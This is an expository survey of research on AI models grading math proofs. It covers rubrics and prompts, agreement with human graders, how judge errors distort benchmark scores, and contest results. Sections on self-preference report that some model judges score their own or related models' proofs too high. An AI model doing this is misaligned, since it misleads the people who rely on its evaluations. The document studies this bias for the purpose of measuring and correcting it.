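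Ma and colleagues, who wrote the two ProofBench prompts, measured how the instructions affected the level of the marks, though with other judges. Besides the strict and flexible instructions described earlier, they tried a basic version with little guidance on using the marking scheme. Every judge gave its lowest marks under the strict version. Across the three versions, the average mark given by o3 varied by 0.47 points out of 7, compared with 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37 for o4-mini.

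The *QED-Nano* team adopted the strict prompt, with a marking scheme but no reference solution. In a second test, on problems like those in the training set, adding a reference solution raised GPT-OSS-20B's error slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B had an error of 1.16, which the team thought too small a gain for the extra cost.

### The judge usually matters more than the wording

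Ospanov and colleagues had four judges grade their 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO with planted errors under each of three prompts from earlier projects. All the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Each judge graded every solution 16 times, and the most frequent mark counted. The table shows how far each judge's average mark was above or below the human average, in points out of 7.

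| Judge | MathArena prompt | ProofGrader prompt | ProofAutoGrader prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.71 | −1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +1.33 | +1.49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | +1.89 | +1.93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | +2.21 | +2.34 |

Changing the prompt moved a judge's average score by at most 0.44 points, while switching judges under the same prompt changed the average by up to 3.4 points, almost half the scale. The judges ranked in the same order by average score under all three prompts.

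The strictness of the ProofAutoGrader prompt also depends on the judge. Of the three prompts, it produced the lowest marks with DeepSeek as judge and the highest with the other judges. A benchmark that changes its judge therefore changes its grading standard, even if it uses the same published prompt.

The sample has only six underlying problems, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally. But Ma and colleagues found the same ordering on 435 natural proofs. With the flexible instructions and the same materials, the judges' scores ranged from about right on average for o3 to 1.8 points too high for GPT-4o. That difference is several times the effect of rewording the instructions. But changing the procedure, such as from grading whole proofs to grading single steps, can matter as much as changing the judge.

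### Stricter, or just mistaken?

A judge may give a low mark because its standard is strict or because it has misread the proof. The mark alone doesn't show which, but error rates help. When a judge only becomes stricter, it fails more proofs, both correct and incorrect, so its false rejection rate rises and its false acceptance rate falls. When it gets better at reading proofs, both rates can fall.

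The experiment with two rubrics allows this comparison. Gonzalez and colleagues report all the rates except GPT-5.2 Pro's false rejection rate under the expert rubric, which can be calculated from its pass rate.

| Judge | Rubric | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Expert | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Course | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Expert | 38.0% | about 9% |
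| GPT-5.2 Pro | Course | 34.4% | 11.0% |

For both judges, the course rubric lowered the first rate and raised the second by similar amounts, as expected from a change in strictness. Under either rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer errors of both types than DeepSeek-V3, so it agrees better with the experts and isn't merely more lenient. The course rubric had little effect on Llama 4 Maverick, whose acceptance rate for proofs that the experts had failed fell only from 74.8% to 72.1%.

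In some runs, Gonzalez and colleagues let the judges write a critique as well as a mark, and the critiques often described a serious flaw in a proof that the judge then passed. Those judges had found the mistake but given it too little weight, which better instructions about penalties might fix. A judge that missed the flaw would need to be better at mathematics.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model with human teaching assistants at grading students' proofs. The model often found the real mistake but called it more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed students to skip. On the quality of solutions, graduate assistants agreed with undergraduate assistants 87% of the time but with the model only 67% of the time, and much of that gap is due to the model's different grading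 standard.

The results for the April lemmas don't show why Gemini 3.1 accepted 66% of GPT-5.5's proofs. It may allow small gaps, or it may have missed errors that GPT-5.5 caught. To find out, experts would have to read some of the proofs on which the two judges disagreed.

### Rubrics written by models

Models wrote many of the standards in these experiments. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both sets of university rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts then revised them. GPT-5.2 Pro was also the judge whose average mark came closest to the experts'. That may be because it is the best judge, but rubrics in its own wording may also be easier for it to apply. Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether judges favored their own proofs and found almost no such preference, but the check did not cover whether a judge had drafted the rubric.

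Expert revision did not remove every problem. In the permutation question, Eₙ is the number of alternating permutations of 1, …, n, which go up and down in turn, and E(n, k) is the number of permutations with exactly k descents, places where the next number is smaller. The question asks for a proof that Eₙ is the alternating sum of the numbers E(n, k), but this is false for every even n. For n = 2, the permutation 12 has no descents and 21 has one, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, although alternating permutations of two numbers exist. Under both rubrics, a model has to correct the question to get full marks.

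The second test of graders in *QED-Nano* used no human marks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes and gave the marks that the team treated as correct. GPT-OSS-20B's error of 1.19 on that test means that it agrees fairly well with Gemini. This is useful for replacing Gemini with a cheaper grader, but it is little evidence of agreement with mathematicians.

One of those schemes also shows what can go wrong when a judge follows a model-written scheme literally. Let c be a positive whole number, and let a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. Every divisor of m other than m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. If aₙ is at most 2c + 2, then aₙ₊₁ is at most (c + 1) + 1 + c = 2c + 2, so the sequence never exceeds 2c + 2. It must therefore take some value twice, and it repeats from then on.

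The scheme doesn't require a proof of the bound on d(m), which is the main fact about divisors in the argument. But it caps the mark at 5 out of 7 if the student proves the sequence is bounded but doesn't explain why a value recurs by explicitly mentioning the pigeonhole principle or the finite number of possible values. A strict judge could apply that cap to the proof above, which would then fail with a pass mark of 6 even though it is complete.

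## How far human and model graders agree

Two graders applying the same standard can give the same proof different marks. One may miss an error that the other finds, or they may disagree about how much an error matters. Researchers measure a model judge's accuracy by comparing its marks with a person's, so it helps to know first how often people agree with each other.

### Two people, one proof

The largest of these studies is *The Open Proof Corpus*. Over four weeks, 13 graders marked 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and the rest came from undergraduate contests. All the graders had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect under INSAIT's rules, without seeing the model's name and with a reference solution where one existed.

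Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they gave the same verdict in 90.4% of these cases. If each grader independently makes a mistake with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², because both must be right or both wrong. Setting this equal to 0.904 gives e ≈ 5%. This estimate is probably too low, because the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If one grader overlooks a subtle error, the other may well overlook it too, and their verdicts still match.

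Some agreement is also due to chance. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, so two graders who each passed 43% of proofs at random would agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the graders' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With observed agreement of 90.4%, kappa is (0.904 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.8.

Four graders first tried out the rules on about 300 proofs, and the team rewrote the parts they found ambiguous. A coordinator reviewed the later disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer rules would not have prevented them. Borderline cases were rare, and graders flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

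Partway through, the team began showing graders o4-mini's list of possible problems with each proof, without a verdict. Graders said the lists made them faster and more accurate. The lists don't seem to have swayed them towards o4-mini's verdicts, since graders and the model agreed about as often before the change as after.

Human graders agree less often when there are more possible marks, unless the marking scheme is very detailed. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second person re-mark 50 high-school exam answers using a scheme that gave points for each step. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark their 48 olympiad solutions, which contained planted errors.

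| Study | What people marked | Marks available | Same mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Models' contest proofs | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – |
| Mao and colleagues | School exam answers | Points for each step | 82% | 100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Models' contest proofs | 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad solutions with planted errors | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |

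Agreement can be even lower in more advanced mathematics. *GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, reports agreement scores of 0.57 and 0.52 for two of the experts and classes both as moderate.

### Right answers with faulty proofs

Human grades also show how often a correct final answer comes with an incorrect proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* took 112 problems from four final-answer contests held in 2025, kept only solutions that reached the right answer, and had people grade the proofs.

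Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the team also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Faulty proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

Checking only the final answer therefore passes every bad argument that reaches the right answer, as a very lenient proof grader would. It also hides differences between models, since three models that did about equally well on final answers did quite differently on proofs.

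Graders have to find these faults themselves because the solutions rarely mention them. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of those.

### The 2025 USAMO, marked by people and by models

Petrov and colleagues were among the first to compare human and model marks on the same proofs. Eleven models made four attempts at each of the six problems, producing 264 proofs. Four experts, who had practised on three problems from the previous year's contest, shared the marking, and each proof received two human marks. Three models then marked the same proofs using the same marking schemes.

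The table shows the average total out of 42.

| Model | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (05/28) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
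| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The totals from the human graders are now mainly of historical interest. No model got a third of the points, and the four best earned most of theirs on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Of the other seven models' 168 proofs, only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. A year later, a system had reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO.

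Human graders placed QwQ near the bottom, but o3-mini ranked it first. DeepSeek-R1 (05/28), the version released in May 2025, ranked first with human graders, at 12.6 points, but ninth with o3-mini, at 18.4.

Human graders gave the four strongest models an average of 10.0 points and the other seven an average of 1.5, a gap of 8.5. When o3-mini graded, the averages were 19.9 and 18.1, a gap of 1.8, so subtracting a fixed number of points from its marks would not correct them. The gap was 3.7 points with Claude 3.7 as the grader and 6.7 with o4-mini.

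Petrov and colleagues suggest that o3-mini graded QwQ more favorably because its attempts were simpler, and marked down Flash-Thinking and Grok 3 because their solutions were chaotic. This explanation is doubtful because they also describe QwQ's solutions as often chaotic and barely interpretable.

### Do judges favour their own proofs?

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to mark its own proofs, or those of related models, too high. Petrov and colleagues report that, relative to the human marks, o4-mini gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than other models. The figure for Claude 3.7 was 8.1% more, while o3-mini gave OpenAI's models 3.7% fewer points.

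The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the paper's appendix defines them using the 95th percentile of the differences found after randomly shuffling the labels "OpenAI" and "non-OpenAI". That would measure how large a difference chance can produce rather than the actual difference.

However, the totals in the table show a clear difference. On average, o4-mini scored OpenAI's four models 8.5 points higher than people did, and the other seven models 2.8 points higher. People gave seven models 2 points or less. Of these, o4-mini gave o1-pro 12.8 points, o3-mini 11.1, and none of the others more than 7.1.

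Self-preference may not be the cause, because Claude 3.7, which a rival company developed, also added an average of 16.0 points to the scores of OpenAI's models, compared with 11.2 for the others. Petrov and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro wrote unusually clear and well-organised solutions. A judge that gives marks for clear writing when the mathematics is wrong would favour these models, whichever company built the judge.

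Models may also be bad at spotting their own mistakes. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, four models judged their own proofs and one another's, and three of the four were least accurate on their own. o3 had the largest gap, judging 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of each other model's. The margins of error are about five points, so the gaps for the other models are less certain. A judge could also be inaccurate because it is too harsh on its own work, but a model that makes a mistake while writing a proof seems likely to miss it again while grading.

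Newer results are mixed. Grayzel had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge proofs by three models, including its older relative DeepSeek-R1. Its pass rate was lower than the experts' for all three, by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. The smaller gap for DeepSeek-R1 would fit a small self-preference, but the sample is too small to tell. The study of university proofs described earlier found almost no self-preference.

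### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Some models are about as accurate as people when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested judges on 292 of its proofs, 36% of which were correct. The judges saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution.

| Judge | One attempt | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
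| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5's results are close to the 90.4% agreement between people. GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get by giving every proof a failing grade. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 95%. Allowing for this, GPT-5's single-attempt score corresponds to an error rate of about 6%, close to the estimate for people. But the human figure comes from all the proofs that two people graded, not from these 292, and GPT-5's score has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

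Accuracy also depends on the type of problem. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 70.9%.

Giving the judges a reference solution made little difference to their accuracy, which changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Ma and colleagues found a larger benefit on the scale from 0 to 7, perhaps because a reference helps more in judging how much of a proof is missing than in judging whether anything is missing.

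When a model grader and a human disagree, the model is not always wrong. Grayzel's unanimous jury of three cheap models disagreed with the human verdict on 121 of 1,000 proofs. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-mark 40 of these without being shown either verdict. Its marks matched the human verdict in 22 cases and the jury's in 18. They often depended on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proof. Another model can't settle who was right, but the disagreements do not look like simple misreadings by the jury.

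### Marks from 0 to 7

Model judges are further from human accuracy when they have to give partial credit. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues published a test of 20 judges on their 48 solutions with planted errors. One version of the test gave judges a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the other gave them only the problem and the proof.

The study's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared difference between two graders' marks on the same proof. The denominator is the average squared difference expected if the two lists of marks were paired at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marks.

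Quadratically weighted kappa depends on the proofs as well as the graders. Suppose one grader gives four proofs 7, 7, 0 and 0, and another gives them 7, 6, 1 and 0. The average squared difference is 0.5, while pairing their marks at random would give 21.5, so kappa is 0.98. If the graders instead give 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3, 4, 3, 4, they still differ by one point on two proofs, but random pairing also gives 0.5, so kappa is 0. Kappas are therefore safest to compare when they are measured on the same proofs.

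The two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. The table again uses the mark each judge gave most often across 16 attempts, and "bias" is the gap between the judge's average mark and the human average.

| Judge | Kappa with scheme and reference | Bias | Kappa with neither | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
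| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

No judge reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education. Even when the researchers averaged the 16 marks instead, the best result was 0.69 with the scheme and reference and 0.53 without them.

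Most judges marked too generously with the scheme, but several marked too harshly without it. Ospanov and colleagues think a scheme can lead weaker judges to award most of the points on each line because the proof appears to contain the right steps. This would explain why Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 agreed better with the experts without one.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges without help always gave marks that were too high. The quality of the proofs may explain the difference. The average mark in their collection was 2.4, whereas the solutions with planted errors seem to average about 4. A judge that gives middling marks in uncertain cases will overrate a poor set of proofs and may underrate a better one.

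When the judge had the scheme and reference, taking the most frequent of 16 marks improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single mark. Voting removes random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The researchers got a larger improvement by making the judge argue for each possible mark. In their method, MABGrader, a model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair individual defences are. An algorithm directs more of these ratings to defences that have been rated well or rarely examined. MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.38 to +0.34. It barely changed the kappa of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already 0.64.

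The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so current judges may do better. GPT-5 matched people at pass-or-fail grading but fell short of them here. One likely reason is the finer grading scale. Another is that the errors were planted in otherwise good solutions, where they may be harder to notice than the errors in a typical failed attempt.

### Proofs by models and answers by students

A judge that agrees with people on one kind of text may not agree with them on another. Mao and colleagues tested four judges on 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, and on 224 answers that models wrote to the same problems in the style of students. Experts marked both sets. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the same mark as the expert.

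| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

Two human graders agreed on 82% of the students' answers, so an unclear marking scheme can't explain the low figures in the last column. Exact agreement is easier when more answers deserve full marks, which could account for part of the difference between the columns.

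Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points away from the expert on 64 of the students' answers. In 26 of these, the largest group, the two disagreed about how serious an error was. Gemini often gave credit for the steps after a wrong calculation, although the grading scheme didn't allow it. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in the last 18, unusual formatting or skipped steps caused the difference. Many of these disagreements are therefore about how to apply the grading scheme, which was the same for Gemini and the expert.

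### How grading errors change a score

A judge's errors affect the scores of strong and weak models differently. Let p be the share of a model's proofs that are correct, r the share of correct proofs the judge fails (its false rejection rate), and a the share of incorrect proofs it passes (its false acceptance rate).

Out of 1,000 proofs, 1,000p are correct, and the judge passes a share 1 − r of them. The other 1,000(1 − p) are incorrect, and the judge passes a share a of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the observed pass rate,

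q = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p).

The table compares a lenient judge, with r = 0.05 and a = 0.40, and a strict one, with r = 0.30 and a = 0.02.

| True rate | Lenient judge reports | Strict judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 5% |
| 50% | 68% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 63% |

The lenient judge scores the strong model almost exactly right but gives the weak one more than eight times its true score. A weak model writes mostly incorrect proofs, so the judge has many chances to pass one by mistake. A strong model writes few incorrect proofs, so the judge's leniency hardly affects its score. The strict judge rarely passes a bad proof, so it scores the weak model accurately, but it underrates the strong model because it fails 30% of that model's many correct proofs.

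The error in the score is q − p = a(1 − p) − rp, which is zero when p = a/(a + r). A judge overstates the score of every model with p below that point and understates the score of every model above it. The point is 89% for the lenient judge and 6% for the strict one, so the lenient judge scores almost every model too high and the strict one scores almost every model too low.

Both judges also make models look more alike. The formula can be written as q = a + (1 − r − a)p, so the true gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.55 for the lenient judge and 0.68 for the strict one. An 85-point gap between true rates of 5% and 90% shrinks to 47 points under the lenient judge and 58 under the strict one. On the 2025 USAMO, o3-mini's grading also reduced the gap between strong and weak models, from 8.5 points to less than 2, although those were average marks and not pass rates.

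The formula applies to human graders too. If people misgrade 5% of both correct and incorrect proofs, they would report a true pass rate of 5% as 9.5%. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, where 43% of the proofs passed, the same errors would nearly cancel out, and the true rate would be about 42%.

### When the formula can correct a score

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

p = (q − a)/(1 − r − a).

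This is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from model judges. The correction given earlier for GPT-5.5's AdvancedMathBench score used the same method.

The correction works only if the judge passes correct and incorrect proofs at different rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this condition as 1 − r − a ≠ 0. If the rates are equal, the judge's pass rate is the same whatever the value of p.

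A small value of 1 − r − a also makes the corrected score less precise. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected score grows as 1/(1 − r − a)², so halving 1 − r − a doubles the margin of error.

Measuring r and a also requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on many proofs. Suppose the lenient judge passes 100 of a model's 200 proofs. The corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40)/0.55, or 18%. If people had measured r and a on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, the 95% margin of error would be about 24 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 42%. With 500 proofs of each kind, the margin would still be about 14 points.

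The error rates must also come from proofs like those in the benchmark. Grayzel tested the same three judges, with the same prompt, on two collections of olympiad-style and contest proofs. The rates in the table are derived from the published results.

| Judge | IMO-GradingBench: a | r | ProofBench: a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
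| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% | 5% | 39% |

All three judges were stricter on ProofBench. Gemma passed 24.8% of the proofs there, close to the experts' 21.6%. Correcting Gemma's figure with its error rates from IMO-GradingBench would give (0.248 − 0.278)/0.675, or about −4%, which is impossible.

A judge's error rates should be the same for every model a benchmark compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of rates for all models can make the worse of two models look better.

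For example, suppose model A proves 40% of the problems and model B proves 50%. The judge rejects 10% of correct proofs from both, but it accepts 40% of A's incorrect proofs and only 10% of B's, perhaps because A is related to the judge. The resulting scores are 60% for A and 50% for B. If the benchmark's makers correct both scores with the average false acceptance rate of 25%, they get 54% for A and 38% for B. The order is still wrong, and A's false lead has grown from 10 points to 15. Correcting both scores with the same rates can never change their order, because a higher observed score always gives a higher corrected one.

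Separate rates for each model would fix this example, but people would have to mark a sample of every model's proofs. The formula also covers only pass-or-fail scores, so average marks out of 7 would need a fuller version. Some evaluations use more human marking instead. People review every solution after MathArena's 2026 jury has graded it, and First Proof relies on human referees.

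## Comparing contest scores across years and graders

The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Petrov and colleagues ran the 2025 evaluation, and an overlapping team ran the 2026 one for *Beyond Benchmarks*. The two evaluations graded proofs differently, so some of the rise could be due to the grading.

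### The 2026 USAMO

| Model | Share of marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% |

These percentages are all consistent with a maximum of 168 marks, the total for four attempts at each of the six problems. If that was the maximum, GPT-5.5 lost three marks across 24 proofs and GPT-5.4 lost eight.

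Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes from several reference solutions, using Ma and colleagues' method. Some drafts were so rigid that they ruled out small variations on a valid approach, and the team had to make major changes to most of them. After the grading, the team concluded that it had still underestimated the schemes' effect, because small wording problems often misled the judges and caused many of their disagreements with human graders. In Ma and colleagues' own trial, by contrast, experts had approved nearly all the drafts. Such faults may be hard to notice until a judge applies the scheme to an unexpected proof.

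Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format before grading, cutting repetition and tidying the notation without changing the mathematics. This made it harder for a judge to recognise a model by its style or to reward neat presentation. The judges could run code, which helped them check long algebra and test claims numerically.

The jury consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If their marks were within one point of each other, the proof received the lowest mark, because the team had found that model judges tend to be too generous. Otherwise, each judge marked the proof again after seeing all three assessments, and the proof received the lowest of the new marks.

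The paper recommends that rule, but a bug changed it in the actual run, so the lowest mark stood whenever the judges' marks were within two points of each other. Marks of 7, 6 and 5 should have led to a second round, but the proof got 5 straight away. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses the two-point version of MathArena's procedure for its own jury.

The team then reviewed every solution by hand, using the jury's explanations to speed up the work. Many models had tried to solve two geometry problems with pages of algebra, so the reviewers checked those solutions less thoroughly. They assumed that the three judges together had found every relevant fault, and mainly checked that similar faults received similar deductions. On these two problems, which made up a third of the exam, a mistake that all three judges missed could therefore have led to no deduction.

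### How the judges marked their own models

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives separate results for the three models that also served as judges.

| Grader | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

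The jury's totals differ from the final human totals by at most one mark out of 168. This is a good result, but the human reviewers had read the jury's reasons, so the two sets of marks are not independent.

Gemini scored its own proofs 11.3 percentage points higher than human graders did, and Claude scored its own 11.9 points higher. Gemini was even more generous to Claude's proofs, scoring them 19.1 points higher than the human graders did. But a lenient grader can add more points to weak proofs, because those proofs lost more marks in the first place. Of the marks that human graders deducted, Gemini restored 44% on its own proofs and 36% on Claude's, while Claude restored 22% on its own and 23% on Gemini's. These shares show a slight sign of self-preference in Gemini and none in Claude, and general leniency explains most of the excess.

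Taking the lowest mark limits the effect of a judge that favours its own proofs, because that judge can't raise the result as long as another marks them properly. Here GPT-5.4 was mainly responsible for keeping the marks down, and its totals alone were as close to the human totals as the jury's were.

### Better models or easier marking?

Lenient grading could not have given the 2025 proofs a near-perfect score. The highest total from a model judge was 23.8 out of 42 (57%), which o3-mini gave to QwQ's proofs.

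A stricter pass mark would not lower GPT-5.5's score much either. If the model lost three marks in total, at most three of its 24 proofs scored below 7, so at least 87.5% earned full marks.

Other details of an evaluation can matter more than the pass mark. Luong and colleagues also had people grade models on the 2025 USAMO, as part of IMO-ProofBench, and all three models that were also in Petrov and colleagues' study scored higher in IMO-ProofBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.3% compared with 24.5%, o4-mini 23.8% compared with 19.0%, and o3 52.4% compared with 21.7%. Both studies used human graders and the same problems, so the 31-point difference for o3 must come from the prompts, the model settings, the marking guidelines, the graders or luck. Luck could explain much of it, since one extra complete proof in a single attempt at the exam is worth 17 points.

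Even if 52.4% is the fairer starting point, the rise to 98.2% is still 46 points. No model has published scores for both years, so the scores can't show whether the 2026 problems were easier for models. GPT-5.5 also came out after the contest, though GPT-5.4's score is nearly as high.

Most of the rise at the top must therefore come from better models. The choice of grader matters more for models in the middle of the table. With Gemini as the only judge, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 66% instead of 47%. That 19-point difference is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

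### The 2025 IMO

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the IMO, the minimum for a gold medal. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* notes that each got full credit on the five problems it solved, so neither total depended on partial credit.

The IMO's own graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, according to SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each of its proofs independently and agree on a score. Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders could check them.

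Google's and OpenAI's proofs differed in style. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that collects reactions from that week, Dolinar said that graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". One reader quoted there thought a Google proof was good but found OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. Clarity affects how much work a grader has to do to determine whether a proof is correct.

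Publicly available models did much worse on the same six problems. Balunovic and colleagues report that they all scored below 40%, including GPT-5, which got the 16 points described earlier. The models scored this low even with best-of-32, in which a model writes 32 answers to a problem, compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and submits only the winner. People then graded that answer.

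The gap between 35 and 16 points partly reflects differences in the help the systems received, as well as differences between the models. Google gave its system a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching IMO problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes how Huang and Yang reached the gold-medal level on the same contest with models that were public at the time, using a harness in which a model repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. In the first version of that work, the prompts also suggested trying induction on one problem and coordinates on another. Those hints are short, but finding the right approach can be a large part of solving an olympiad problem.

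### What official grading adds

The coordinators who mark IMO papers use a confidential marking scheme. The leaders of each student's team argue for the student's paper, and the coordinators consult one another so that similar papers get similar marks. When a company recruits former medallists to grade its model's proofs, they can follow the mathematics but can't compare the proofs with hundreds of students' papers.

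At the 2026 IMO, the coordinators marked the proofs from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* more strictly than every model judge involved. NVIDIA built the paper's system from its Nemotron models. After the contest, a jury of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the proofs about 32 points, compared with the official 30. The jury takes the lowest of its three marks, so all three must have been too high. It was wrong on the same two problems as the system's own verifier, which suggests that models from four companies share a weakness as judges. Adding more models to a jury may not remove this kind of error.

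The NVIDIA team also left its system running after the 4.5-hour limit. After 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching, it found a new solution to Problem 6, and a panel of mathematicians, grading without the official scheme, gave it 4 out of 7. That would bring the total to 33, but the team keeps 30 as its result and labels the extra points unofficial.

Official graders at the Putnam have also marked AI proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that they gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running in a harness that drafts and verifies proofs, a score that would have placed it among the top three contestants. The graders used the same marking schemes as for students' papers. But the AI's solutions were marked only in the second round, when graders look again at the best papers, and the researchers had corrected formatting errors by hand.

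Readers can learn little from an official mark about how a system produced its proofs. In 2025, Dolinar cautioned that the IMO could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The public scoreboard includes students who get zero on a problem, but companies can withhold poor results, so the scores they announce may be better than the typical one.

### The 2026 IMO

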